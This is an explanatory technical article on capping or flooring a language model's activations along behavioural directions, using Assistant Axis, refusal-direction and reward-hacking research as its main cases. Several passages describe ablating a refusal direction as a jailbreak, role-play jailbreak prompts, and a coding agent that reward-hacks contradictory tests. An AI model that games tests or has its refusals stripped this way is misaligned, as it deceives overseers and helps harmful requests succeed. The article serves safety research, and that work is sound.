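# Bounding a language model's activations along behavioural directions during generation

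## What it means to bound an activation

Bounding an activation means keeping one measurement of a language model's internal state within chosen limits while the model writes. The measurement tracks some behaviour, such as how closely the model keeps to its role as an assistant or how near it is to cheating on a programming test. While the measurement stays within the limits, the model runs as usual. When it crosses a limit, added code shifts the internal state back, fully or in part, and the model continues writing from there. This requires no retraining or change to the prompt. The best-known version is activation capping. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as a way to keep chat models from slipping into other characters during a conversation.

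### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each token begins as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers (Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Lu and colleagues studied, has 80). Each layer computes an update from the token's own numbers and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list.

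This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. Here, an activation, usually written h, is the content of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, h has 1,600 numbers, and in large models it can have tens of thousands.

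A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Much of the work on steering models starts from the conjecture that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation space. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. If the hypothesis holds for a behaviour, a single vector v of length 1 can represent that behaviour. The dot product of h and v is the projection, p, which measures how far the activation h lies along v. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

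Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracked cheating. For a token with h = (5, 5, 2), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7. For a token with h = (3, −1, 4), it is 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 1, so the first token lies much further towards cheating than the second. Subtracting 3 times v from the first activation gives (3.2, 2.6, 2), which has a projection of 4. The third number stays the same because v's third entry is 0. In general, subtracting a multiple of v leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

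A high projection does not prove that the model is misbehaving. Templeton and colleagues found directions for deception, but they warn that knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and that both differ from actually lying. A model that summarises a news story about exam fraud may well score high on a cheating direction, and any method that acts on the projection will then intervene even though the text is harmless.

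### Steering by addition and ablation

Steering means deliberately changing a model's activations. The simplest kind, steering by addition, adds the same multiple of v to every token's activation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model continued another text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. They added the difference at only some positions in the text, while later work, including the steering experiments of Lu and colleagues, usually adds the steering vector at every token.

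Ablation removes an activation's whole component along a direction. If the activation h has projection p on the unit vector v, ablation subtracts p times v from h, which leaves a projection of zero. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both ablation and addition on 13 open chat models. In each model they found one direction whose removal, at every layer and every token, stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a steered Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous.

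The yoga answer is an extreme case of a general weakness in steering by addition. The request contained nothing to refuse, but the method still added the vector at full strength. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in text-to-speech models. Addition applies the same offset whether the current state is below, at or past the desired level. Because these models generate each step from their own earlier output, the offsets compound over a long passage, and the method has no condition for stopping. Text models also generate from their own earlier output, so the same concern applies to them, although how quickly the damage builds up will depend on the model and the size of the offset.

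Ablation adjusts to the current activation by subtracting its exact component along the direction. The result is always a projection of zero, which may not be an ordinary value for that direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that ablation removes the information about refusal without guaranteeing that the edited vector is meaningful. It gives the example of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a model whose output became nonsense under ablation. Ablation also raises a token's negative projection to zero, which moves the activation towards the behaviour that the operator wanted to suppress.

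The table compares the effects of three edits on four tokens with different projections on the imaginary cheating direction. The edits are adding −4 times v, ablation, and a bound that acts only on projections above 4.

| Projection before | After adding −4 | After ablation | After a bound at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Only the last token lies far out along the direction. Addition and ablation move all four.

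Needless edits matter more if v overlaps with other directions in the model, and it probably does. Templeton and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose a second direction w has length 1 and its dot product with v is 0.1. Moving an activation by 4 along v then also moves it by 0.4 along w. One shift of that size may have no noticeable effect, but it is more likely to matter when repeated at every token and for every concept that overlaps slightly with v.

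### Acting only outside a range

A bound corrects an activation only when its projection onto the behavioural direction falls outside a chosen range. The range can have an upper limit, called a cap, a lower limit, called a floor, or both. A cap suits an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, while a floor suits one that should not fade. The Assistant Axis is the direction from an average of role-played characters to the default assistant, and although the method used on it is called activation capping, it sets a floor. In a summary of the study, Anthropic explains that pushing a model towards the assistant all the time could make it harder to misuse but risks hurting its abilities, so the researchers looked for a "light-touch" intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

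*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for preferring a bound. It deals with reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the intended task. The researchers expect a bound to make smaller changes on average, which are less likely to push the activation into regions where the model produces garbage. They also expect it to make fewer changes. If each edit carries a small chance of an unwanted side effect, making fewer edits lowers the chance of at least one occurring. For illustration, if that chance were 1 in 1,000 and independent for each edit, editing 1,000 tokens would give a 63% chance of at least one side effect, while editing 50 tokens would give about a 5% chance. Nobody has measured the actual rate. Finally, they argue that a bound makes the model more predictable,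 because its activations can lie in only part of the space along v, which leaves less for a developer to understand and check.

Meek and colleagues present these as advantages in principle, and they concede that narrowing the spread of activations could harm performance in some settings, though they did not see this happen. In their experiments, the strongest results came from steering by addition with a vector optimised for the purpose. The argument also depends on where the limit is set, because a cap in the middle of the ordinary range would edit a large share of harmless tokens and lose most of its selectivity.

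Every method of this kind needs a direction, a limit and a strength of correction. The direction usually comes from comparing average activations on text that shows the behaviour with those on text that does not. Treating a behaviour as one direction is a simplification, even for refusal, the best-studied case. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares different types of refusal and finds that their directions are not identical but share a large component. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 groups of prompts suppressed refusal broadly. A bound can act on this shared component, but some varieties of a behaviour may lie partly outside the bounded direction.

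The limit is a threshold, τ, which researchers normally choose from the distribution of projections recorded on sample texts. Some researchers limit a slightly different quantity. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies a floor to the cosine between the activation and a direction for coherent English. The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, so an activation cannot pass the floor just by being large.

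The strength of a correction is how much of the excess it removes. If a token's projection is 7 and the threshold is 4, the excess is 3. A hard clamp removes all of it, which puts the projection at the threshold. A soft bound that removes half the excess leaves the projection at 5.5, which disturbs the text less but gives a weaker guarantee about the behaviour.

### How the method developed

Shifting a network's internal state along a direction is an older idea than the chat model. By 2016, researchers working on image generators could move a picture along a direction that corresponded to smiling. For language models, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, which needed as few as two prompts where some earlier methods had run an optimisation for each new vector. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders,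 networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active parts known as features. In Anthropic's public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. In this work, clamping a feature means fixing its activity at a chosen value, which overrides the feature's own activity at every token. Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in June 2024. Conditional activation steering, also from that year, steered only when a condition was met, but it checked the condition once, on the prompt, and then steered the whole answer or none of it. Activation capping, introduced in January 2026, checks at each token whether to intervene. It was first applied to a model's character, and by October 2026 Meek and colleagues had applied it to reward hacking.

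### Jailbreaks, judges and access

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so researchers who want to test a safeguard usually need jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign the model a character willing to comply, such as an "evil AI", and drew 1,100 of them from a collection that covers 44 categories of harm. Ablating the refusal direction works on the model's internals, but it is also a jailbreak, and Arditi and colleagues presented it as one.

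An LLM judge then normally grades the thousands of answers. This is a second language model that reads each answer and labels it according to written instructions, for example as harmful or harmless. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals more crudely, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a phrase search cannot detect whether the rest of an answer is dangerous, so they added a safety classifier. LLM judges also make mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. The judge that labelled sentences as cheating or not for Meek and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. A gap of a few percentage points between two methods could therefore come from grading errors.

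Bounding an activation requires access to the model's internals. Verdini and colleagues describe the usual mechanism, a hook, which is a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. It rewrites the current token's activation and passes it on, leaving the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings unchanged. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this sort of steering needs access to the internals at every step of generation. A company can therefore bound the models it runs, but a customer who only sends prompts and receives text cannot. Anyone can bound a model whose weights are public, which is why Lu and colleagues worked with open versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. However, a bound does not restrain anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the hook.

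## How a direction for a behaviour is found

Researchers have found most of the directions they bound by subtracting one average activation from another. A direction can also be the axis along which a set of activations varies most, or it can come from gradient descent or a sparse autoencoder. Any of these directions may track a behaviour without influencing it, so researchers also have to check what happens when they move an activation along it.

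### Difference in means

The difference in means is μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation on text that shows the behaviour and μ⁻ is the average on text that does not. Dividing this difference by its length gives the unit vector v. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this the mass-mean direction and propose it as a simple alternative to training a classifier.

Suppose each of a model's activations is a list of three numbers, and the model answers each of two programming questions twice, once by cheating and once honestly. Averaging the activations over the tokens of each answer gives one activation per answer.

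| Answer | Question | Activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 1 | (6, 4, 1) | 6.8 |
| Cheating | 2 | (4, 6, 3) | 7.2 |
| Honest | 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1.8 |
| Honest | 2 | (1, 2, 3) | 2.2 |

The cheating answers average (5, 5, 2) and the honest ones average (2, 1, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number depends on the question and not on the cheating, and it cancels because both groups include an answer to each question. If the researcher had only a cheating answer to question 2 and an honest answer to question 1, the difference would be (1, 6, 2) and v would be about (0.16, 0.94, 0.31). The effect of a cap along that vector would depend partly on the question.

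The choice of text therefore matters more than the arithmetic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common design that takes a multiple-choice prompt and appends either the answer that matches the behaviour or the answer that does not. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) use more closely matched pairs for deception. Both members of a pair contain the same true statement, cut off five words before its end so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. They differ only in the system prompt (the standing instruction that a chat model receives before the conversation), which describes the assistant as honest or as deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio use only the statement's tokens, because the system prompt contains the label.

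Sycophancy means deferring to a user's stated belief over the accurate answer. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in their data, the reply agrees with a user who is right. Without those examples, the direction could have tracked agreement of any kind.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same subtraction to characters. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 human and non-human roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts telling a model to play it. Lu and colleagues also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model they studied answered every question under every prompt, producing 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 in total.

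The default assistant answered the same 240 questions five times, which also gave 1,200 responses. Four of the rounds used a neutral system prompt, such as "Respond as yourself", and one used no system prompt.

Models do not always play the part they are given, so an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the responses into three groups: those where the model fully took on the role and did not mention being an AI, those where it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes, and those where it refused or ignored the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group and kept the other two apart, so a role such as robot could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. A group counted only if it had at least ten responses for that role. Without this filter, responses where the model was told to play a pirate but answered as an ordinary assistant would have pulled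 the pirate average towards the assistant and weakened the contrast.

They then averaged the residual stream over all the response tokens that remained for each role, which gave one role vector per role and group. If d is the same average for the default assistant, and r₁ to rₙ are the n vectors from fully played roles, the Assistant Axis is

d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

They computed it separately at every layer. Each role vector has the same weight in the average, however many responses survived the filter.

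To interpret the axis, Lu and colleagues repeated the extraction for 240 character traits and compared the resulting vectors with the axis. In Qwen 3 32B, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lay towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" towards the other. The axis does not measure harmfulness directly. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, so a floor on the axis keeps the model away from both, even though a model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often.

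Lu and colleagues also extracted role vectors from the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained as an assistant, by feeding it responses the chat version had written. Each vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the chat version's vector for the same role. They take this as a sign that models learn to distinguish characters during pretraining. The result also suggests that a role vector represents the character expressed in a passage, whether or not the model wrote it.

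### Principal components of the role vectors

Unlike a difference in means, principal component analysis doesn't require the researcher to choose two groups to compare in advance. It first subtracts the average of all the role vectors from each one, giving the centred vectors r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The first principal component is the direction along which these vectors spread out most, which is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of squared projections, (r₁·v)² + (r₂·v)² + … + (rₙ·v)². The second component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on.

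Lu and colleagues ran this analysis on between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

The analysis used only the role vectors, so it did not determine in advance where the default assistant would lie. Lu and colleagues projected the assistant onto the first component and found it 3% of the range from one extreme. On the other nine of the top ten components, it lay between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer extreme. This is better evidence than the contrast vector alone could give, because a contrast between the assistant and everything else always places the assistant at one end.

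The cosine between the first component and the Assistant Axis exceeded 0.60 at every layer and 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. This is strong agreement, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. The two directions still differ substantially, because a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, where half of each vector's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to the other.

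Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector to anyone repeating the work, because the largest variation among roles may not concern the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama model in their main experiments, the default assistant fell at neither end of the first component. Steering with the first component and steering with the contrast vector had similar effects, but capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less.

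### Subtracting "decline" from "hacking"

Meek and colleagues needed a direction for a behaviour that occurs in a few sentences of a very long transcript. They used transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent on tasks whose tests contradict each other, so that only a hack can pass them. Of 103 transcripts, 42 ended in a successful hack, and they used 24 of those to construct directions.

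Each transcript came divided into segments of about a sentence, and an LLM judge had already labelled those in which the model was hacking. Meek and colleagues had the judge add a second label, "decline", for segments in which the model explicitly rejected a hack or accepted that the tests would fail. They represented each segment by the average activation over its tokens.

For each label, they took the difference within each transcript between the average of the segments with that label and the average of the other segments. This comparison cancels much of what is specific to the transcript's programming task. They then averaged the differences over the transcripts, weighting each transcript equally. This gave a hacking vector and a decline vector, which they scaled to length 1 to get a and b. The final direction u is a − b, also scaled to length 1.

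The cosine between a and b was 0.35, although they correspond to opposite decisions. Both kinds of sentence occur where the model decides what to do, usually late in its reasoning and shortly before a tool call (a command such as editing a file or submitting a solution), so comparing hacking with all other text picks up those circumstances as well as the hacking.

The subtraction removes the part that the two vectors share. The hacking vector a can be written as (a + b)/2 plus (a − b)/2, and the parts are perpendicular when a and b have the same length. With a cosine of 0.35, the shared part (a + b)/2 accounts for (1 + 0.35)/2, or about 68%, of the hacking vector's squared length. So roughly two thirds of what distinguished hacking segments from the rest of the transcript also distinguished segments that declined to hack. A cap along a alone would have tended to push against declining too.

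Meek and colleagues tested their explanation of the shared part by building a direction for the approach of an action. They compared tokens 20 to 60 places before the end of a stretch of reasoning with tokens more than 200 places before the end. They excluded stretches that contained hacking or declining, and matched the two groups of tokens by how long the model had already been reasoning. The direction had a cosine of 0.63 with the shared part, which supports the idea that much of the shared part concerns being about to act.

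The subtraction did not remove this completely. The approach-to-action direction had a cosine of −0.24 with u, because a decision to decline usually comes with a decision to submit and stop. Pushing an activation away from hacking along u therefore also pushes it somewhat towards finishing the task. If honest submissions rise under such a cap, part of the rise could come from this push towards finishing.

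The same team built another direction from transcripts in which the system prompt listed principles against reward hacking. They took the average activation on sentences that cited the principles and subtracted the average on the rest of the reasoning, again within each transcript. The principles had labels such as "ARH1", which the researchers removed before averaging so that the vector would not simply represent the label. They used this direction with a floor.

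### Directions trained by gradient descent

All the directions described so far summarise activations that a model produced on its own. A researcher can instead use gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model itself, to search for the vector v that changes the model's output most effectively. The model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. Dunefsky and Cohan introduced steering vectors of this kind in 2025, training each to make some continuations of a prompt more likely and others less likely.

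Meek and colleagues adapted the method to a set of 108 examples. Each prompt is the latest user message and the model's reasoning up to a sentence in which it commits to a hack. That sentence is the continuation to suppress. In a second pass, the judge removed sentences in which the model only considered a hack. The continuations to promote are six short statements, for instance that the model should not game the tests and should submit its honest attempt if the task is impossible.

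Let P(yₖ) be the probability that the steered model assigns to the k-th token of a continuation, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The losses for a promoted and a suppressed continuation are

L⁺ = −Σ log P(yₖ)

L⁻ = −Σ log(1 − P(yₖ))

L⁺ falls as the promoted tokens become more likely, and L⁻ falls as the suppressed tokens become less likely. The quantity that training minimises is the sum, over all continuations of both kinds, of

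max(0, L − λ)²

where L is the continuation's own loss and λ is a target, which Meek and colleagues set at 5. A continuation with a loss of 8 contributes 9 to the sum, and one with a loss of 4 contributes nothing. For a promoted statement of 20 tokens, a loss of 5 means an average probability of about 78% per token. Training thus stops working on an example once the steered model handles it well enough. Meek and colleagues introduced this rule because pushing a few examples much further could make the output incoherent.

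They trained one version of the vector with steering by addition and another through the cap. In the second version, every forward pass during training applies the same operation that the model will undergo in use:

h ← h − max(0, h·v − τ) v

The vector v appears twice in this formula. The projection h·v determines whether the cap acts and how strongly, and the final v determines which way the activation moves. Unlike a vector computed as a difference in means, a trained vector is adjusted for both roles at once. Training therefore favours a v for which h·v crosses the threshold in the passages before a hack, and which makes the hack less likely when subtracted.

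However, the loss does not penalise a vector that also crosses the threshold on harmless tokens, because all 108 prompts lead up to a hack and no term covers ordinary text. Any selectivity in the resulting cap therefore has to come from the choice of threshold or from chance.

Optimised vectors are also harder to interpret. Meek and colleagues used the J-lens to list the words that each direction most promotes. For u, the list included "disguised" and "trick" at the hacking end, and Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" at the other. The lists for the optimised vectors were mostly digits, punctuation and unrelated fragments. Optimised vectors also depend on the sentences chosen as targets. When the researchers moved from coding to natural-language tasks, where there was nothing to submit, they trained new vectors on statements that only rejected the hack.

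### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods above start with a named behaviour and find a direction for it. Sparse autoencoders, which Lu and colleagues mention as an unsupervised alternative to contrasting pairs, produce many directions that are named only afterwards.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on activations recorded from a great deal of text. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activity for each of many features. In the basic design, the activity of feature i is

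fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a vector and bᵢ a number, both learned. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature and tries to rebuild the activation as a constant vector plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … over all the features. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. The penalty pushes most activities to zero, so each activation has to be explained by a few features. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the most active features.

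Suppose an autoencoder has two features, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a constant of zero. If the features have activities of 7 and 2 for the activation (5, 5, 2), the autoencoder rebuilds it as (4.2, 5.6, 2). The squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activity, the total loss for this activation is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the total loss over many activations, and features that recur in the text tend to get their own directions.

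The autoencoder is trained without labels for cheating or characters. To find a feature for a behaviour, a researcher looks at the passages in which each feature is most active, or compares feature activities on text with and without the behaviour. This can find directions that nobody thought to look for, but a behaviour may be spread over several features, or the autoencoder may have missed it. Bajwa and Poesio review a comparison in which researchers at Apollo Research tested classifiers built on autoencoder features against differences in means and logistic regression. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts.

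A feature also differs from the other directions in having two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ measures the feature's activity, and changing that activity moves the activation along the decoder vector dᵢ. A clamp on a projection instead uses v both to measure the activation and to change it.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

A direction predicts a behaviour if projections onto it separate text with the behaviour from text without it, and it causes the behaviour if moving activations along it changes what the model does. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. For example, a model that screens job applicants may represent an applicant's gender, and projecting its activations onto a direction could predict that gender accurately,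 even if the screening score doesn't depend on it.

To test whether a direction predicts the behaviour, researchers use it to classify held-out examples, which played no part in finding it. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour has a higher projection onto the direction than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Meek and colleagues used this score on eight held-out transcripts to choose the layer for their direction. A harder test uses a different kind of text from the one used to find the direction. Bajwa and Poesio fitted their deception direction on simple facts, then tested it on scenarios where the honest and deceptive cases share the same question and answer, word for word, and only the background information makes the answer deceptive.

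Steering tests whether a direction causes the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that adding it once moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. In the example of the four answers, that means adding 5v. They then try multiples from −2 to 2 and measure the effect. The result depends on the measure, because steering can change how a model perceives a text without bringing out the behaviour. In their experiments, the measures of perception and behaviour sometimes contradicted each other.

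The Assistant Axis passed a test of this sort. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the unsteered models usually adopted while still identifying themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made the models take on the roles fully. Qwen, told to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced mystical and theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma, so testing a direction at one strength does not establish its effect at another.

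Meek and colleagues steered along u while their model wrote short stories in which the main character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Without steering, the character lied in 33% of 120 stories. Steering towards hacking raised this to 56%, and steering equally hard the other way lowered it to 27%, so the direction evidently influences more than code. The effect was uneven. In a story about a job interview, the character lied more often when the model was steered away from hacking, 18 times out of 20 compared with 14, but the difference could be chance with so few stories.

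A direction that predicts a behaviour well does not necessarily cause it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports one direction that predicted its label better than chance, but ablating it changed nothing. Such gaps arise partly because the best direction for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a classifier on activations, fits a boundary between the two groups and uses the direction perpendicular to it, which may not be the direction in which the behaviour varies.

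Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The behaviour adds or subtracts (1, 0), and the topic of the text adds or subtracts (1.2, 1.6), so both affect the first number. The four combinations are:

| Behaviour | Topic | Activation | Projection, difference in means | Projection, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Present | B | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
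| Absent | A | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Absent | B | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The difference in means gives (1, 0), exactly the direction of the behaviour, but no threshold on the projections onto it separates the groups, because the topic also shifts those projections. Logistic regression with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) finds a direction of about (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the topic's influence and separates the groups perfectly. Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt as logistic regression reducing interference from an overlapping feature. The tilt is a drawback for steering, because moving an activation along (0.8, −0.6) changes the topic as well as the behaviour.

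A bound has to both measure the behaviour and correct it. If it used the difference in means, it would sometimes act because of the topic, but its corrections would change only the behaviour. A bound that used logistic regression would act on the right tokens, but each correction would also disturb the topic. Lu and colleagues use a single vector for measuring and correcting, as do Meek and colleagues, but the method allows separate vectors.

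The difference in means is also more reliable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its data into two halves by topic and fitted a direction to each half. For the smaller of two models, on English text, the agreement between the two directions was 0.858 with the difference in means and 0.516 with logistic regression, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In Yoruba, neither method produced a stable direction (0.105 and −0.016). High accuracy does not show that a direction is stable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) trained logistic regression to recognise true statements, and its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every regularisation strength. The paper left this classifier out of its main analysis because the features it relies on depend on that arbitrary setting.

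Earlier studies of truthfulness found that the difference in means steered better than logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as other classifiers. But these studies used different models and behaviours from those that favour logistic regression for detection. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference in means was better at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

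## Hard clamps: caps, floors and bands

A hard clamp moves any projection that has passed its threshold exactly onto the threshold. For an activation h with projection p onto a unit vector v, and a threshold τ, a cap is

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) v

and a floor is

h ← h + max(0, τ − p) v

When the projection is within its limit, the max is zero and the activation doesn't change. A band combines a floor at a lower threshold τ₁ with a cap at an upper threshold τ₂.

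Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 2, 5). The projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. With a floor of 3, the shortfall is 0.8, so the clamp adds 0.8v and the activation becomes (1.48, 2.64, 5). With a cap of 1.5, the excess is 0.7, so the clamp subtracts 0.7v and the activation becomes (0.58, 1.44, 5). A band from 1.5 to 3 leaves h unchanged.

### Why activation capping is a floor

Lu and colleagues define activation capping as

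h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With a projection of 2.2 and a threshold of 3, the min is −0.8. Subtracting −0.8v adds 0.8v, as in the floor example above. With a projection of 3.5, the min is 0 and nothing changes. The formula sets a lower limit, and Lu and colleagues mention in a footnote that replacing min with max gives an upper one. The formula leaves an activation unchanged if it lies unusually far towards the assistant end, although they describe the method as keeping projections within their typical range.

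Whether a limit is a cap or a floor depends on the sign chosen for the direction v. Reversing v turns every projection p into −p, so a floor of 3 on the Assistant Axis is also a cap of −3 on the reversed axis. The sign matters to anyone implementing the method from its name, because a cap on the Assistant Axis, with the axis oriented as Lu and colleagues define it, would limit how close the model could come to its assistant role.

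### The smallest change that satisfies the limit

A hard clamp is the smallest change to the activation that brings the projection within its limit. To show this for a cap, let θ = cv + w be any change to h, where w is perpendicular to v. The new projection is p + c, and the squared length of θ is c² + ‖w‖².

The cap requires p + c ≤ τ. Since w adds length without affecting the projection, the shortest change has w = 0. If p ≤ τ, the best choice is c = 0. Otherwise, the value of c closest to zero that meets the limit is τ − p, which gives the cap's correction, θ = −(p − τ)v. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the floor, and a band needs at most one of the two corrections at a time.

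In the example, changing only the second number of h from 2 to 1.125 would also lower the projection to 1.5. That change has length 0.875, compared with 0.7 for the cap. But length in activation space is only a proxy for the effect on the text, because a model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### A band on a classifier's score

This way of deriving a clamp predates activation capping. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) took it from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system in a desired state. Their method, Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo), gets its directions from logistic regression. At each layer, a classifier multiplies the activation by a learned vector W and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a text is toxic. The operator then chooses a range for the score.

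To apply the range, the method converts each limit on the score into a threshold on W·h. A maximum score of 0.005, for example, becomes τ = ln(0.005 / 0.995), or about −5.3. When W·h passes the threshold, the correction is

θ = ((τ − W·h) / ‖W‖²) W

Dividing by the squared length of W is necessary because W does not have length 1. In their main comparisons with other methods, Cheng and Amo Alonso used a range from 0 to 0.005. A score of 0 corresponds to a W·h of minus infinity, so the lower limit had no effect and the band worked as a cap.

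Cheng and Amo Alonso minimise the change at each layer separately. Minimising the total change across all layers would be ideal, but a change at one layer alters the activations at every later layer, and no simple formula solves this larger problem. With the layer-by-layer approach, every clamped layer still meets its limit, although the total change may be larger than necessary.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, clamping activations from about the eighth layer onwards. The models continued texts from their first ten words while the clamp limited toxicity, negative sentiment or the use of English instead of Spanish. When they set narrow bands at different points between 0 and 1, the classifiers' scores for the clamped activations fell inside the band in every setting.

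The generated text followed the limits less closely. Lower limits gave fewer toxic and negative continuations, but even the most extreme settings didn't eliminate them. The switch to Spanish worked best. A separate language classifier rated the continuations as Spanish with an average probability of 0.987 for Llama, 0.988 for Mistral and 0.913 for Gemma.

### A floor on attention to an image

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) uses the same mathematics to set a floor that needs no training examples. Vision-language models convert an image into tokens and then write about it, and they often mention objects that aren't in the image. The method aims to prevent this by keeping up the model's attention to the image.

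To compute attention, a layer multiplies the current activation by a matrix to get a query, then scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the query with that token's key, a stored vector. The higher the score, the more information the current token draws from that earlier token. Let m be the current token's average score over all the image tokens. Jana and colleagues took about 3,000 object words from 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and sorted them by m into nine groups. In the group with the lowest m, about 28% of the words named an object that was not in the image, compared with roughly 9–12% in the groups with higher m.

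The image's keys stay the same while the model writes, so m equals g·h for a vector g that depends only on those keys and the model's weights. This makes g the direction for the floor, with a new g for every image and layer. The correction is

h ← h + α (max(0, τ − m) / ‖g‖²) g

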